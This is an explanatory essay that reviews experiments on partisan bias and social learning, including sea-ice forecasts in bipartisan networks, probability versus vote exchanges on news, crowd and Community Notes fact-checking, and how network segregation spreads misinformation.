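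Some evidence also suggests that seeing answers from a one-party group does not help people judge whether a statement is true. Espina and colleagues (2023) asked 180 people in one study and 240 in another to judge 20 political statements, balanced between the two sides. Participants then saw answers from either people with similar politics or a politically mixed group, and judged the statements again. Only those who saw the mixed group's answers became more accurate than a control group.

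One possible reason is that judgements of truth don't include wild guesses that peers can correct. If everyone in a party too readily accepts statements that suit their politics, seeing each other's answers will confirm the mistake. People from the other party make the opposite mistake, so seeing their answers can help, but only if people are willing to learn from opponents. In the mathematical model in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, people who would all agree if they saw a fair sample of the population's choices may instead polarize if they mostly see the other side's.

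## Peer networks and the Arctic sea-ice graph

The graph of Arctic sea ice that ends with the 2013 upturn is a good test of whether people can learn from political opponents, because conservatives misread it more often than liberals do. In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) used the graph to compare people who answered alone with people who saw forecasts from both political sides. Becker and Centola also worked on the one-party network experiments described in the previous section.

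Between March 2017 and March 2018, the researchers recruited 2,400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half called themselves liberal and half conservative. The researchers sorted them by ideology, not party, though news coverage often calls them Democrats and Republicans. Participants looked at NASA's graph and had one minute to forecast the extent of the ice in 2025. They could then revise their forecast twice.

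Two-fifths of the participants answered alone. The rest joined networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives. Every member had four randomly assigned neighbours and saw those neighbours' average forecast before each revision. The researchers gave everyone the same number of neighbours because a well-connected person with a biased answer could have misled the whole network.

The study used 12 networks of each of three kinds. In the plain networks, people saw only their neighbours' average forecast. In the logo networks, they also saw the Democratic donkey and the Republican elephant below the average. In the ideology networks, they saw the average with the usernames and political ideologies of their four neighbours, but not which neighbour gave which forecast.

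The researchers paid participants according to how close their forecasts came to 4.04 million square kilometres, a figure based on NASA's projections. An exact answer earned $2.50, an answer within 1% earned $1.25, and answers further away earned smaller amounts. Participants knew only that more accurate answers would earn more. To keep opinions of NASA from influencing the forecasts, the researchers didn't tell participants that the right answer came from the agency.

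The main measure was simpler and counted a forecast as having the right trend if it was below the last point on the graph, and the wrong trend if it was above it. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC, 2013) put the average extent for September 2013 at 5.35 million square kilometres. With that as the last point, a forecast of 5.3 has the right trend and one of 5.4 has the wrong trend. A forecast of 1.0 also has the right trend, although it is much further from 4.04 than 5.4 is.

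### Answers before and after

Across the main experiment and five extra trials, 60.6% of conservatives and 74.1% of liberals gave the right trend in their first answer. About a quarter of liberals also got the trend wrong, which suggests that endpoint bias affected both sides. Prior beliefs could explain the 13.5-point partisan gap, since someone who already doubts that the climate is warming has more reason to think an upturn might last.

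By the third round, the gap between conservatives and liberals had disappeared in the plain networks. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals ended with the right trend. Accuracy rose much less among people who answered alone, by 3.1 percentage points for conservatives and 4.7 for liberals, and the conservatives' gain could be due to chance. If these groups started at the overall averages, conservatives ended at about 64% and liberals at about 79%.

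The advantage of the plain networks over answering alone was therefore about 25 points for conservatives and 7 for liberals, a large effect for a five-minute exercise. In the logo networks, by contrast, the gap stayed at about its original level, according to a passage from the paper that Inverse quotes.

Centola told Penn Today that new scientific information does not change people's minds, but interaction in egalitarian networks does. The experiment doesn't support the claim about information, because people who answered alone received no new information after seeing the graph. Their small gains show only that a few more minutes of thought made little difference. In several of the experiments described earlier, people changed their views when they received new evidence. The network experiment also can't show that equality between members mattered, because every network had the same layout.

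### Reading the graph or following the neighbours

People in the plain networks could have reached the right trend without understanding the graph any better. Suppose a conservative first forecasts 6.0 million square kilometres and sees that the neighbours' average is 5.1. Moving halfway towards that average gives 5.55, which still has the wrong trend. If the average stays the same and the person moves halfway again, the forecast falls to about 5.33. This is just below the last point on the graph, so the person now has the right trend but may not have looked at the graph again.

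Following the neighbours worked because most of them were right. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, about 67% of a bipartisan network would have started with the right trend. Suppose everyone ignored the graph after the first answer and adopted whichever trend most of their four neighbours favoured, keeping their own if the neighbours were evenly split. The table compares the result of one such revision with the actual final answers.

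| Group | Right trend after one round of copying | Right trend at the end of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives in bipartisan networks | 77% | 88% |
| Liberals in bipartisan networks | 82% | 86% |
| Conservatives in conservative-only networks | 68% | 71% |

The comparison is rough, since real participants saw an average instead of a count and revised twice. But copying alone would produce much of the improvement and would help conservatives more in politically mixed groups. On a graph that misled most people, copying could have made the group less accurate. The experiment used only one question, so it can't show how often peers would help on other questions.

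A follow-up experiment gives some evidence that people did more than copy their peers. The researchers recruited another 677 people and showed them the individual answers of four scripted peers, along with the mean. Two answers were above the last point on the graph and two were equally far below it, so the mean was level with that point. Someone who moved part of the way towards the mean would get closer to that level but never cross it.

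When the peers had no political labels, more conservatives switched from the wrong trend to the right one than the other way round. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). Liberals also improved. Seeing forecasts in opposite directions may have made some people look at the graph again.

There are other possible explanations. The follow-up had no group that answered alone, and people in the main experiment improved slightly even without peers. The scripted peers' answers also changed after the first round, following a statistical model of real participants' behavior, so their mean may have moved away from the last point. The two wrong answers came from the ten most inaccurate answers that the researchers considered usable, which may have made them easy to dismiss.

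A better test would give people a different graph afterwards and have them read it alone. If they had learned to look at the whole series, they should not be misled by the new graph's last point either. Guilbeault and colleagues did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that they could not identify any long-term effect on beliefs about climate change. A conservative who lowered a forecast in the experiment may have held the same view of global warming a week later as before.

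The sample is another reason for caution, because the participants had chosen to do paid tasks online and those who reported their age were mostly under 45, among both conservatives and liberals. The researchers think the initial partisan gap might be larger in a representative sample. The response to peers in such a sample is harder to predict, since older or more politically committed conservatives might be less willing to revise their forecasts.

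### Conservatives among conservatives

The five extra trials tested what happens when people see answers only from their own side. Each had one network of 40 conservatives and one of 40 liberals, with no party logos or labels. By the end, 71.3% of conservatives gave the right trend, 17 points below conservatives in the plain bipartisan networks. Liberals did about as well in one-party networks as in bipartisan ones, and ended 10.2 points above liberals who had answered alone.

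Bipartisan networks therefore seem to have helped conservatives without harming liberals. This is a little surprising, because liberals in these networks had less accurate neighbours than those in liberal-only networks. But the experiment had only five liberal-only and five conservative-only networks, so it could easily have missed a modest harm to liberals.

Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that conservatives showed no significant improvement in one-party networks, and describe this as preliminary evidence that conservative echo chambers can fail to remove bias. But the share with the right trend rose from 59.2% to 71.3%, a gain of about 12 points, compared with 3 among conservatives who answered alone. The gain was not significant largely because there were so few groups. The researchers used a signed-rank test, which counts each network as one observation. With five networks, the smallest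 p-value its exact two-sided version can give is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

so even if all five had improved, the result would have missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. The reported p-value of 0.125 is what the test gives if four networks improved and the fifth either stayed the same or declined by less than any of the others gained. The final accuracy of the conservative-only networks was also not significantly different from that of conservatives who answered alone, but five networks against 12 control groups is a weak test of that too.

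The result is thus closer than it first seems to that of Becker, Porter and Centola, who found that accuracy improved in one-party networks on eight other factual questions. In both studies, partisans moved towards the truth without hearing from the other side. But the partisan gap shrank on the other questions, while it probably changed little on sea ice. Liberals led conservatives by about 16 points at the start of the extra trials. If they ended near the 86% reached by liberals in bipartisan networks, they still led by about 15.

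The results may differ because people made different kinds of mistakes. Peers from one's own party can correct a wild guess about immigration, but about 40% of conservatives made the same mistake about the sea-ice graph. A conservative whose four neighbours are all conservatives will often see an average that supports that mistake, and adding liberals makes this less likely. The measures also differed, as Becker and his co-authors looked at how far estimates were from the truth and the sea-ice study looked mainly at which side of a line they fell on.

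### Whether party cues block learning

The experiment became best known for its results with party logos. Centola told Penn Today that the improvements "vanished completely" once the elephant and donkey appeared on the screen. Akpan (2018), in *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts*, likewise reported no social learning in the networks with political cues. Dannagal Young, a communications psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Akpan that people who are reminded of their party think as partisans first.

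The results differ when measured by the size of people's errors. The researchers measured how far each forecast was from 4.04, leaving out the 1% of answers above 100 million square kilometres. The table gives the fall in average error between the first and last rounds, in millions of square kilometres, and the p-value for the comparison with people who answered alone.

| | Conservatives: fall in error | p-value | Liberals: fall in error | p-value |
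|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered alone | 0.33 | | 0.18 | |
| Plain networks | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Networks with party logos | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Networks with peers' ideology | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.58 | below 0.01 |

Conservatives' errors fell by almost exactly the same amount in all three kinds of network. Guilbeault and colleagues say that learning was particularly present in the plain networks because only those differed significantly from answering alone. But p-values of 0.05 in one comparison and 0.12 in another are not evidence that the two effects differ, especially when the estimates are nearly identical. Liberals' average error fell more in networks with cues than in plain ones. One plain network where their error rose by 0.88 accounts for part of this difference, but even without it, the average fall in the plain networks would have been only about 0.36.

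So the case that cues block learning rests mainly on whether forecasts have the right trend, and small differences in how far people move can have a large effect on that measure. The conservative in the earlier example started at 6.0, moved halfway towards an average of 5.1 twice, and reached 5.33. If a party logo had made this person move only 45% of the way each time, the final forecast would have been 5.37, which has the wrong trend, though the error would still have fallen by 0.63 instead of 0.68. If many people started at a similar distance from the line between a right and a wrong trend, a slight reluctance to follow peers could look like a complete failure to learn.

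Average error is also an imperfect measure, because a few wild guesses can dominate it. If someone first answers 30, sees four neighbours' answers near 5, and then revises to 10, the group's average error falls a great deal, but the revision is weak evidence of how people read the graph. Corrections like this could have reduced error by similar amounts in every network, even if cues stopped other people from changing their minds about the trend.

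The researchers therefore also looked only at conservatives who had started with the wrong trend. In the plain networks, these people lowered their forecasts by 0.45 million square kilometres more than similar people who answered alone. In the networks with logos or ideology, the change in forecasts was not detectably different from that of people who answered alone (p = 0.31 and 0.58). This is better evidence than the overall error figures that cues weaken learning, but it again compares each kind of network with answering alone and doesn't directly compare networks with and without cues.

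The networks are also hard to compare directly because the researchers ran them in separate periods, starting with the plain networks, then those with peers' ideology, and finally those with logos. In each period, they randomly assigned people to a network or to answer alone, but they did not randomly assign people between networks with and without cues. A change in who took part or in the news could therefore have contributed to the difference. First answers were similar in all the periods, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

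The follow-up with scripted peers avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see the same four answers with or without political labels. The labels matched the usual pattern, with "conservative" beside the two high forecasts and "liberal" beside the two low ones. Conservatives improved significantly without labels (p = 0.02) but not with them (p = 0.21), while liberals improved in both cases. The researchers say the labels significantly dampened conservatives' learning. But if the two estimates were about equally precise, the difference between them would have a p-value of about 0.45, so the follow-up adds little evidence for that effect.

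A label gives people information about the source, so a conservative who thinks liberals exaggerate climate change can reasonably discount a liberal's forecast. The logos contained no information about who had given which answer. If they really did reduce learning, the effect would be harder to explain as sensible distrust, and Young's account would be more plausible. People might still have taken the logos as a hint that their neighbours were political activists. Guilbeault and colleagues say that their results fit many psychological explanations and don't show which is correct.

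Later experiments on other questions suggest that party labels weaken learning without stopping it. When Molleman and colleagues collected election forecasts, Republicans discounted Democrats' predictions only slightly, and people who relied more on their own side's predictions also tended to rely more on the other side's. However, every prediction came with a party label, so the study can't show how much people would have learned without labels.

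*Partisan Political Beliefs and Social Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which partisans mistrusted the other side but were still willing to consult peers about political facts. Those who consulted peers were correct no more often than those who didn't. This result may look less encouraging than the sea-ice result because participants chose whether to consult others, and people who know less may be more likely to ask. In the sea-ice networks, everyone saw their neighbours' answers.

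Some of the practical advice based on the experiment goes well beyond what it tested. Young told Akpan that journalists should stop describing policy in terms of what Republicans say and what Democrats say, but nobody in the experiment read a news story. Hiding party symbols while people compare forecasts may well help, and it is easy to try. But a newspaper that leaves out which party supports a bill also withholds information that readers may reasonably use.

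### The ice in 2025

Participants were forecasting sea-ice extent for 2025. The Met Office's *Arctic and Antarctic end-of-season report* (2025) gives an average of 5.23 million square kilometres for that September, 1.51 million below the 1981 to 2010 average. This figure comes from a European satellite series that usually gives higher values than the American series used for the 2013 figure of 5.35 million.

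In the American series, NSIDC (2025) put the lowest daily extent at 4.60 million square kilometres, on 10 September. NASA Earth Observatory's *Arctic Sea Ice Ties for 10th-Lowest on Record* (2025) ranks that minimum as tied with 2008's. By 25 September the extent had grown to 4.82 million, according to the Alaska Climate Research Center (2025). The monthly average must have been above the daily minimum, and about 4.8 million would fit these readings.

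The people who forecast a decline from the last point on the graph were therefore right about the direction. But the experiment's "true" answer of 4.04 was too low, probably by about 0.8 million square kilometres. If the average was 4.8, a forecast of 5.5 would have been slightly closer than one of 4.0. Yet the researchers would have scored the 5.5 as the wrong trend and paid 15 cents for it, compared with $1.25 for the 4.0.

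The experiment's error figures thus measure how closely people agreed with NASA's projection, not how well they predicted the ice. The people who expected a recovery did not necessarily read the graph better. September ice varies a lot from year to year, and the Met Office reports that most expert predictions made in June and July 2025, only a few months ahead, were also too low. The September extent has hardly changed overall since 2007, but every September since then has had less ice than any September before 2007 in the satellite record, and the ice has continued to shrink in all other months.

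## Peer networks and the belief and spread of true and false news

People who forecast sea ice can move their estimates slightly towards the average of their peers' forecasts, but when people ask one another about a news story, they usually want a yes-or-no answer about whether it is true. Peers also affect which stories people see, because many stories reach a person only if someone they know shares them.

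### Votes and probabilities

Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker (2021), in *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, tested whether the form in which people give their answers affects what they learn from each other. They recruited 900 Americans through Mechanical Turk in late 2018 and put them in 45 groups of 20, mixing Democrats, Republicans and independents at random. Each group judged four real news items, two true and two false according to the fact-checking site Snopes. The items came from a set of 12 on subjects such as vaccines, terrorism and domestic politics.

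In 15 of the groups, people voted on whether each item was true. In the other 30, they estimated the probability that it was true, from 0 to 100. Everyone answered three times, and before the second and third answers, people in the voting groups saw what percentage of their group had voted each way, while people in the probability groups saw their group's average. Nobody saw anyone else's party, and the researchers paid people according to the accuracy of their final answers.

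A probability carries more information than a vote because it includes how sure the person is. Suppose a story is false, and five people put the probability that it is true at 60, 60, 60, 10 and 10 percent. If they vote, "true" wins three to two, and the three who are wrong see that most people agree with them. If they exchange probabilities, they see an average of 40 percent. When everyone moves halfway towards it, the answers become 50, 50, 50, 25 and 25, and after another round they are 45, 45, 45, 32.5 and 32.5, so all five think the story is probably false.

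Probabilities also let people signal small changes of mind. If someone drops from 90 to 60, the group's average falls, but their vote would stay the same. However, the five people in the example reached the right answer only because the two confident ones were right. If the story had been true, the same exchange would have misled the other three. Exchanging probabilities helps when confident people are right more often than hesitant ones, and on political news they may not be. In the headline experiments described earlier, more confident people were more biased.

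The odds of revising in the right direction were nearly eight times as high in the probability groups as in the voting groups. This comparison favours the probability groups because even lowering an estimate for a false story from 70 to 69 counts as an improvement, while a voter can improve only by changing their vote.

Guilbeault and colleagues therefore also converted the probabilities into yes-or-no answers, counting anything above 50 as a judgement that the story was true. Among people who started with the wrong answer, those in the probability groups were still more likely to end with the right one, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.05). It was clearer for the groups' collective answers (p < 0.01), which the researchers took from the majority vote or the average probability. These figures count only corrections, not changes from right to wrong. The experiment can compare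 the two ways of exchanging answers, but no one answered alone, so it can't show how much people would have improved just by thinking again.

### Whether the partisan gap disappeared

According to the abstract, exchanging probabilities eliminated polarization. The evidence is a measure of trust, the share of items people judged to be true. Republicans trusted more items than Democrats did at the start, and the researchers report the median difference across groups.

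| Republicans' trust minus Democrats' trust | Voting groups | Probability groups |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 13.5 points | 7 points |
| Final answer | 14.2 points | about 2 points, after a fall of 5 |

The fall in the probability groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the remaining gap was not (reported as p < 0.12). If that p-value was about 0.12, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if the parties trusted the news equally. This is weak evidence of a remaining difference, but it doesn't show that the difference is zero.

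The gap was also almost twice as large among voters in the first round, before anyone had seen a peer's answer, so the difference must have come from the wording of the question or chance. A fall of 5 points among voters would have left a gap of about 9, too large to be called eliminated. Comparing the final gaps therefore exaggerates the effect of exchanging probabilities. Comparing how much the gap changed is fairer, and it still favours probabilities.

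A gap in overall trust is also a poor measure of partisan bias. Most of the false items leaned right, because Snopes had evaluated more right-leaning falsehoods. Suppose both parties judge news exactly like the partisan in the earlier signal detection example, and a group sees two true stories, one favouring each side, and two false stories that favour Republicans.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
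| True story that favours Republicans | 85% | 60% |
| True story that favours Democrats | 60% | 85% |
| Each of the two false stories that favour Republicans | 40% | 15% |
| Average trust | 56% | 44% |

The gap is 12.5 points, close to what the voting groups showed, even though neither party is more biased or more gullible. If one of the false stories had favoured Democrats instead, the same bias on both sides would have produced no gap. Guilbeault and colleagues did find that the differences in trust followed the slant of the items, so bias probably contributed to the gap they measured.

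They also call the final answers accurate because both parties ended up trusting about half of the items, and half were true. But someone who believed both false stories and rejected both true ones would also have trusted half. The separate results on corrected answers are better evidence that people learned something.

The make-up of the groups may also have helped. Democrats were 43% of the participants and Republicans 23%, so a typical group had about nine Democrats and five Republicans. Its average therefore leaned towards the Democrats' view. Because most of the falsehoods were right-leaning, following that average usually meant moving towards the truth. A set of left-leaning falsehoods, or groups with more Republicans, would be a harder test. The study gives good reason to let people express doubt when they share their judgments of news, but only suggestive evidence that doing so brings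 Democrats and Republicans closer to agreement.

### Crowds whose members never confer

A platform can also combine people's judgements without showing anyone those judgements until the end. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged as candidates for fact-checking. Unlike the headlines in most earlier experiments, these articles resembled what a platform would need to check.

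In the study, 1,128 Americans each rated the headline and opening sentence or so of 20 articles. Half of the participants also saw the name of the publisher's website. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in full. The researchers then drew politically balanced crowds of various sizes from the lay ratings and compared each crowd's average with the fact-checkers' average.

The three professional fact-checkers all agreed on an article's category, such as true or misleading, only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. A crowd of eight that knew the publisher reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and a crowd of 22 reached 0.66.

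Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can approximate professional judgement. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is more reliable than any one fact-checker's ratings and so is easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, the fourth's ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the three. The crowd of 22 does slightly worse than this fourth professional would, but its members had read only a headline and a few lines.

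The fact-checkers agreed with one another less on political articles than on other subjects (0.56 against 0.69), but the crowd matched their average equally well on both. Balancing the crowd politically helps explain this, because the two sides' biases then cancel, even though each member is as biased as before. With the acceptance rates from the signal detection example, 72.5% of a balanced crowd would accept a true story and 27.5% would accept a false one, whichever party the story favours.

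In this simplified example, a large crowd would always be right if it accepted any story that most members believed. Real crowds do worse because some false stories seem plausible to almost everyone. Using crowds of 26 people who knew the publisher, the researchers could correctly classify about 83% of the articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and 74% of the others.

The raters also worked independently and did not choose which articles they rated. Volunteers on a real platform choose what to rate, many of them for political reasons.

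### Partisan raters on Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, relies on such volunteers in its Community Notes programme. Contributors write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful.

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the programme's pilot, Birdwatch, and found that the volunteers preferred to challenge posts by people they disagreed with politically. However, MIT Sloan reports that when professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the tweets that volunteers had flagged as misleading, at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. This is a lenient test, because fact-checkers often differ, but it suggests that partisans can find real errors when they look for them on the other side.

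To find notes with support from both sides, X's algorithm predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm estimates the positions from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's party. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater's and the note's positions have the same sign, and lowers it if the signs differ. The helpfulness score is what remains after the algorithm accounts for this political match.

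Suppose the overall average is 0.5, and raters have a position of +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Of the 100 people who rate two notes, 90 are on the same side.

| | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Simple average | Note's position | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that pleases one side | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note that both sides like | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.3 |

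A simple average would rank the one-sided note higher, but the algorithm attributes that note's ratings entirely to politics, so they don't raise its helpfulness score. The real version also penalises large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large positions, so it attributes a pattern of ratings to politics wherever politics can account for it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, applied this formula to 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. In the United States, the positions the algorithm inferred closely followed the left-right divide. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. Raters at one end tended to approve of notes on left-leaning accounts and reject notes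 on right-leaning ones, and raters at the other end did the reverse.

The requirement for agreement keeps most notes from being displayed. Only 12% of the notes marking a post as misleading qualified for display, while 85% never received enough ratings from a diverse enough group for a decision. Notes about elections did worse than others written at the same time.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
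|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation qualified. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the system leaves polarizing content under-moderated by design. The percentages alone don't prove this, since people may write more bad notes during an election, and the system is supposed to hide those. But some accurate notes clearly do fail. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a false rumour that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. About fifty people wrote notes correcting it, but none of the notes won agreement from both sides.

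Agreement on a note can also break down after X displays it. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30% later lost their status and disappeared. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to disappear than notes on other subjects.

The researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared, and grouped raters by how similar their past ratings were to those of the note's author. After a note appeared, the ratio of upvotes to downvotes rose among like-minded raters and fell among those with opposing views. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the opposing raters' later ratings, helpfulness scores rose the most for notes that had disappeared. Opposing raters had supplied only 8% of the ratings in the eight-hour window.

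This doesn't establish that people polarize when they see a correction, because display brings in a new audience, and most of the people who rate a note afterwards had not rated it before. The measure also subtracts downvotes from upvotes without dividing by the number of ratings, which rose by 39%. If like-minded raters favoured a note and opposing raters disliked it, more ratings from both groups would push their totals further apart even if neither group's opinion changed. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate personal bias from partisan disagreement or coordinated attacks. They think poor quality is unlikely to explain most of the disappearances, because the notes kept receiving more upvotes than downvotes overall.

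Partisan raters evidently respond to what a fact-checking note contains as well as to whose post it corrects. According to *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025), citing a politically biased source lowered a note's rated helpfulness by 3.8% if the source leaned left and 1.5% if it leaned right. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field study on X, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found notes written by a language model more helpful on average than notes written by people. Among centrists, the advantage was about 10 percentage points.

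The programme has also produced new evidence on whether the left or the right shares more misinformation. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* reports that contributors from across the political spectrum agreed in flagging 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* stresses that bias among the raters does not explain the difference. This answers a common objection to earlier studies, that the professional fact-checkers who decided what was false were biased.

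Requiring agreement from both sides protects against one-sided rating, but it doesn't control which posts people propose notes for. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 12.9% of the right-leaning American posts with a proposed note had one displayed, against 8.3% of the left-leaning posts, but they warn that left-leaning users may delete more of their corrected posts. Like the earlier data on shared links, these figures measure what each side circulates more than how well its voters judge the news.

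### Why segregation helps implausible stories

In early 2025, half of the notes that qualified arrived more than 15 hours after the original post, and by then many people may have seen it. How far a story spreads in those hours depends on who receives it and whether they pass it on.

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2023), in *Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation*, studied this before they ran the experiments on paying people for accuracy described earlier. They start from a simple rule for how likely someone is to share a story they have received:

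chance of sharing = p + b if the story suits the person's politics, or p − b if it does not

Here p is the story's general plausibility and b is the strength of political bias. The model assumes that true stories have a higher p on average, because people are better than chance at telling true from false. It does not assume that people become more biased or more careless among friends who agree with them.

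For example, suppose b is 0.15 and everyone who shares a story reaches three people who haven't seen it yet. The story keeps spreading if each sharer leads to more than one new sharer on average, and dies out if the average is below one. In a mixed network, new recipients are equally likely to come from either side, so the biases cancel and the average is 3 × p. In a fully segregated network, a story travels among people who all have the same bias towards it, so the average is 3 × (p + b) on the side it suits and 3 × (p − b) on the other.

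| New sharers per sharer | Mixed network | Segregated, side the story suits | Segregated, other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible story, p = 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Moderately plausible story, p = 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| Plausible story, p = 0.60 | 1.80 | 2.25 | 1.35 |

The implausible story dies out in the mixed network because half of the people it reaches are opponents who almost never pass it on. In the segregated network, it can survive among its supporters. The plausible story spreads everywhere in both networks, so segregation has little effect on it. The moderately plausible story spreads less under segregation because it no longer takes hold among opponents. If implausible stories are more often false, segregation raises the share of falsehoods among the stories in circulation.

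Stein and his co-authors compare this to an epidemic. A weakly contagious disease spreads little when vaccinated and unvaccinated people mix, but it can spread through a cluster of unvaccinated people. A highly contagious disease spreads in both cases.

The researchers tested the idea in May 2020 with 1,536 Americans from Mechanical Turk, divided into 16 networks, each with 48 liberals and 48 conservatives. Each participant had six neighbours and didn't know their politics. In eight networks, the researchers placed people at random, so an average of three neighbours shared a person's ideology. In the other eight, they put liberals in one half and conservatives in the other, which raised the average to 5.3.

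The researchers released the same 32 messages in every network, which gave them 512 histories to compare. Each message summarised a finding from a social science article that few people would have heard of. Half the messages suited liberals and half suited conservatives, and the researchers had made half of each set false by reversing the findings. Each message started with someone whose politics it suited and went automatically to that person's six neighbours. Recipients could then share it with all their neighbours or discard it, and the researchers asked them to share only what they believed.

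| False messages that suited the recipient's politics | Mixed networks | Segregated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these messages that reached a person | 35.5% | 70.6% |
| Chance that a person who received one shared it | 35.8% | 36.5% |

People were no more willing to share falsehoods in segregated networks, but they received twice as many. Multiplying the two rows suggests that, on average, roughly 13% of people whose views a false message suited both received and shared it in the mixed networks, compared with 26% in the segregated ones. Participants were supposed to share only what they believed, so their similar willingness to share falsehoods suggests that their judgement was no worse in segregated networks.

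Falsehoods also made up a larger part of what people shared, by 7.2 percentage points (p = 0.012 in a one-sided test). As the model predicts, segregation increased sharing the most for the least plausible messages. About the same number of people shared the most plausible ones in both kinds of network.

The experiment supports the mechanism well, because the researchers assigned people to networks at random and repeated the process 16 times. Each message started among its supporters, which made it easier for the message to begin spreading in the segregated networks, as Stein and his co-authors recognise. This helped congenial messages whether they were true or false, so it does not explain why the false ones gained more.

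However, the result applies to false stories only to the extent that people find them implausible. The researchers used a pretest to select messages so that the true ones would be shared more on average. Outside the experiment, people may well find a surprising falsehood more attractive than a dull truth. And if truth affects sharing as little as it did in the earlier headline experiments by Gawronski and colleagues, segregation would help true and false partisan stories about equally. It would still increase the amount of misinformation people see, but not its share of the total.

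Stein and colleagues argue that their estimate is conservative, because real platforms are much larger and show party identities and counts of likes. These features could well make the effect bigger. But the experiment compared almost complete segregation with complete mixing, and most real networks lie between the two.

### Seeing an average and receiving a story

This seems to conflict with the one-party groups described earlier, whose members became more accurate after exchanging estimates.

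The difference is whether people see their neighbours' doubts. In the one-party groups, the average that neighbours saw included everyone's answer, so a conservative who thought the usual conservative answer was far too high pulled the average down. When people pass stories on, their neighbours don't see the doubts of those who chose not to share. Suppose a conservative has six conservative neighbours who all receive a false story, and two share it while four discard it. The conservative receives the story but doesn't learn that four neighbours rejected it. If all six had instead reported how likely they thought the story was to be true, the average might have been 35%, and the conservative would have had a good reason to doubt it.

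Becker, Porter and Centola measured whether people's answers to a fixed set of questions became more accurate, whereas Stein and his co-authors measured which claims people encountered. Participants in Stein's networks never learned what anyone else thought of a message and never revised a decision. A one-party group could therefore improve its members' answers to any question it discusses openly and still expose them to more false stories over a week than a mixed group would.

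One remedy would be to show recipients what earlier readers thought, including those who rejected the story. Stein, Frey and van de Rijt (2023) tested this in *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation*, with 4,000 people in 80 communities that each contained both liberals and conservatives. People took turns rating messages as true or false and could see the earlier ratings. In well-mixed communities, the ratings helped later readers tell true messages from false ones, but where liberals and conservatives were segregated, the ratings made later readers worse at recognizing false messages.

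The order in which people see a story probably matters, because in a segregated community a false story that suits conservatives reaches conservatives first, and they are the most likely to accept it. Later readers then see favourable ratings and find the story more credible than they would have alone. The one-party estimation groups avoided this because everyone gave a first answer before seeing anyone else's. A platform that uses readers' ratings could similarly hide them until enough people from both sides had responded, but the story would circulate without any warning in the meantime.

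Political signals may also weaken collaboration on corrections. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), participants wrote notes about social media posts, and other people rated the notes for context, fairness, relevance, readability and sources. Working together helped less when political signals were shown. This resembles the claim about party logos in the sea-ice experiment, where the evidence was mixed.

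### Diverse friends and trust in the news

Platzman (2025), in *Political Network Diversity and Trust in Online Political Content*, found that people who reported more politically diverse networks believed more of what they saw on social media, whether it was true or false. This is surprising if mixed networks filter out implausible stories, because people with politically diverse friends might then be expected to believe fewer falsehoods.

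*Political diversity in your social circle might come with a surprising trade-off* (Dolan, 2025) describes three studies by Platzman. He first used a 2020 survey of more than 3,000 Americans and scored the political diversity of each person's contacts from 0, if all supported one party, to 1, if the parties were evenly balanced. People with higher scores trusted political information on Facebook and Twitter more, even after he accounted for their party, ideology and demographic characteristics. A person's trust also rose and fell over time with the diversity of their contacts.

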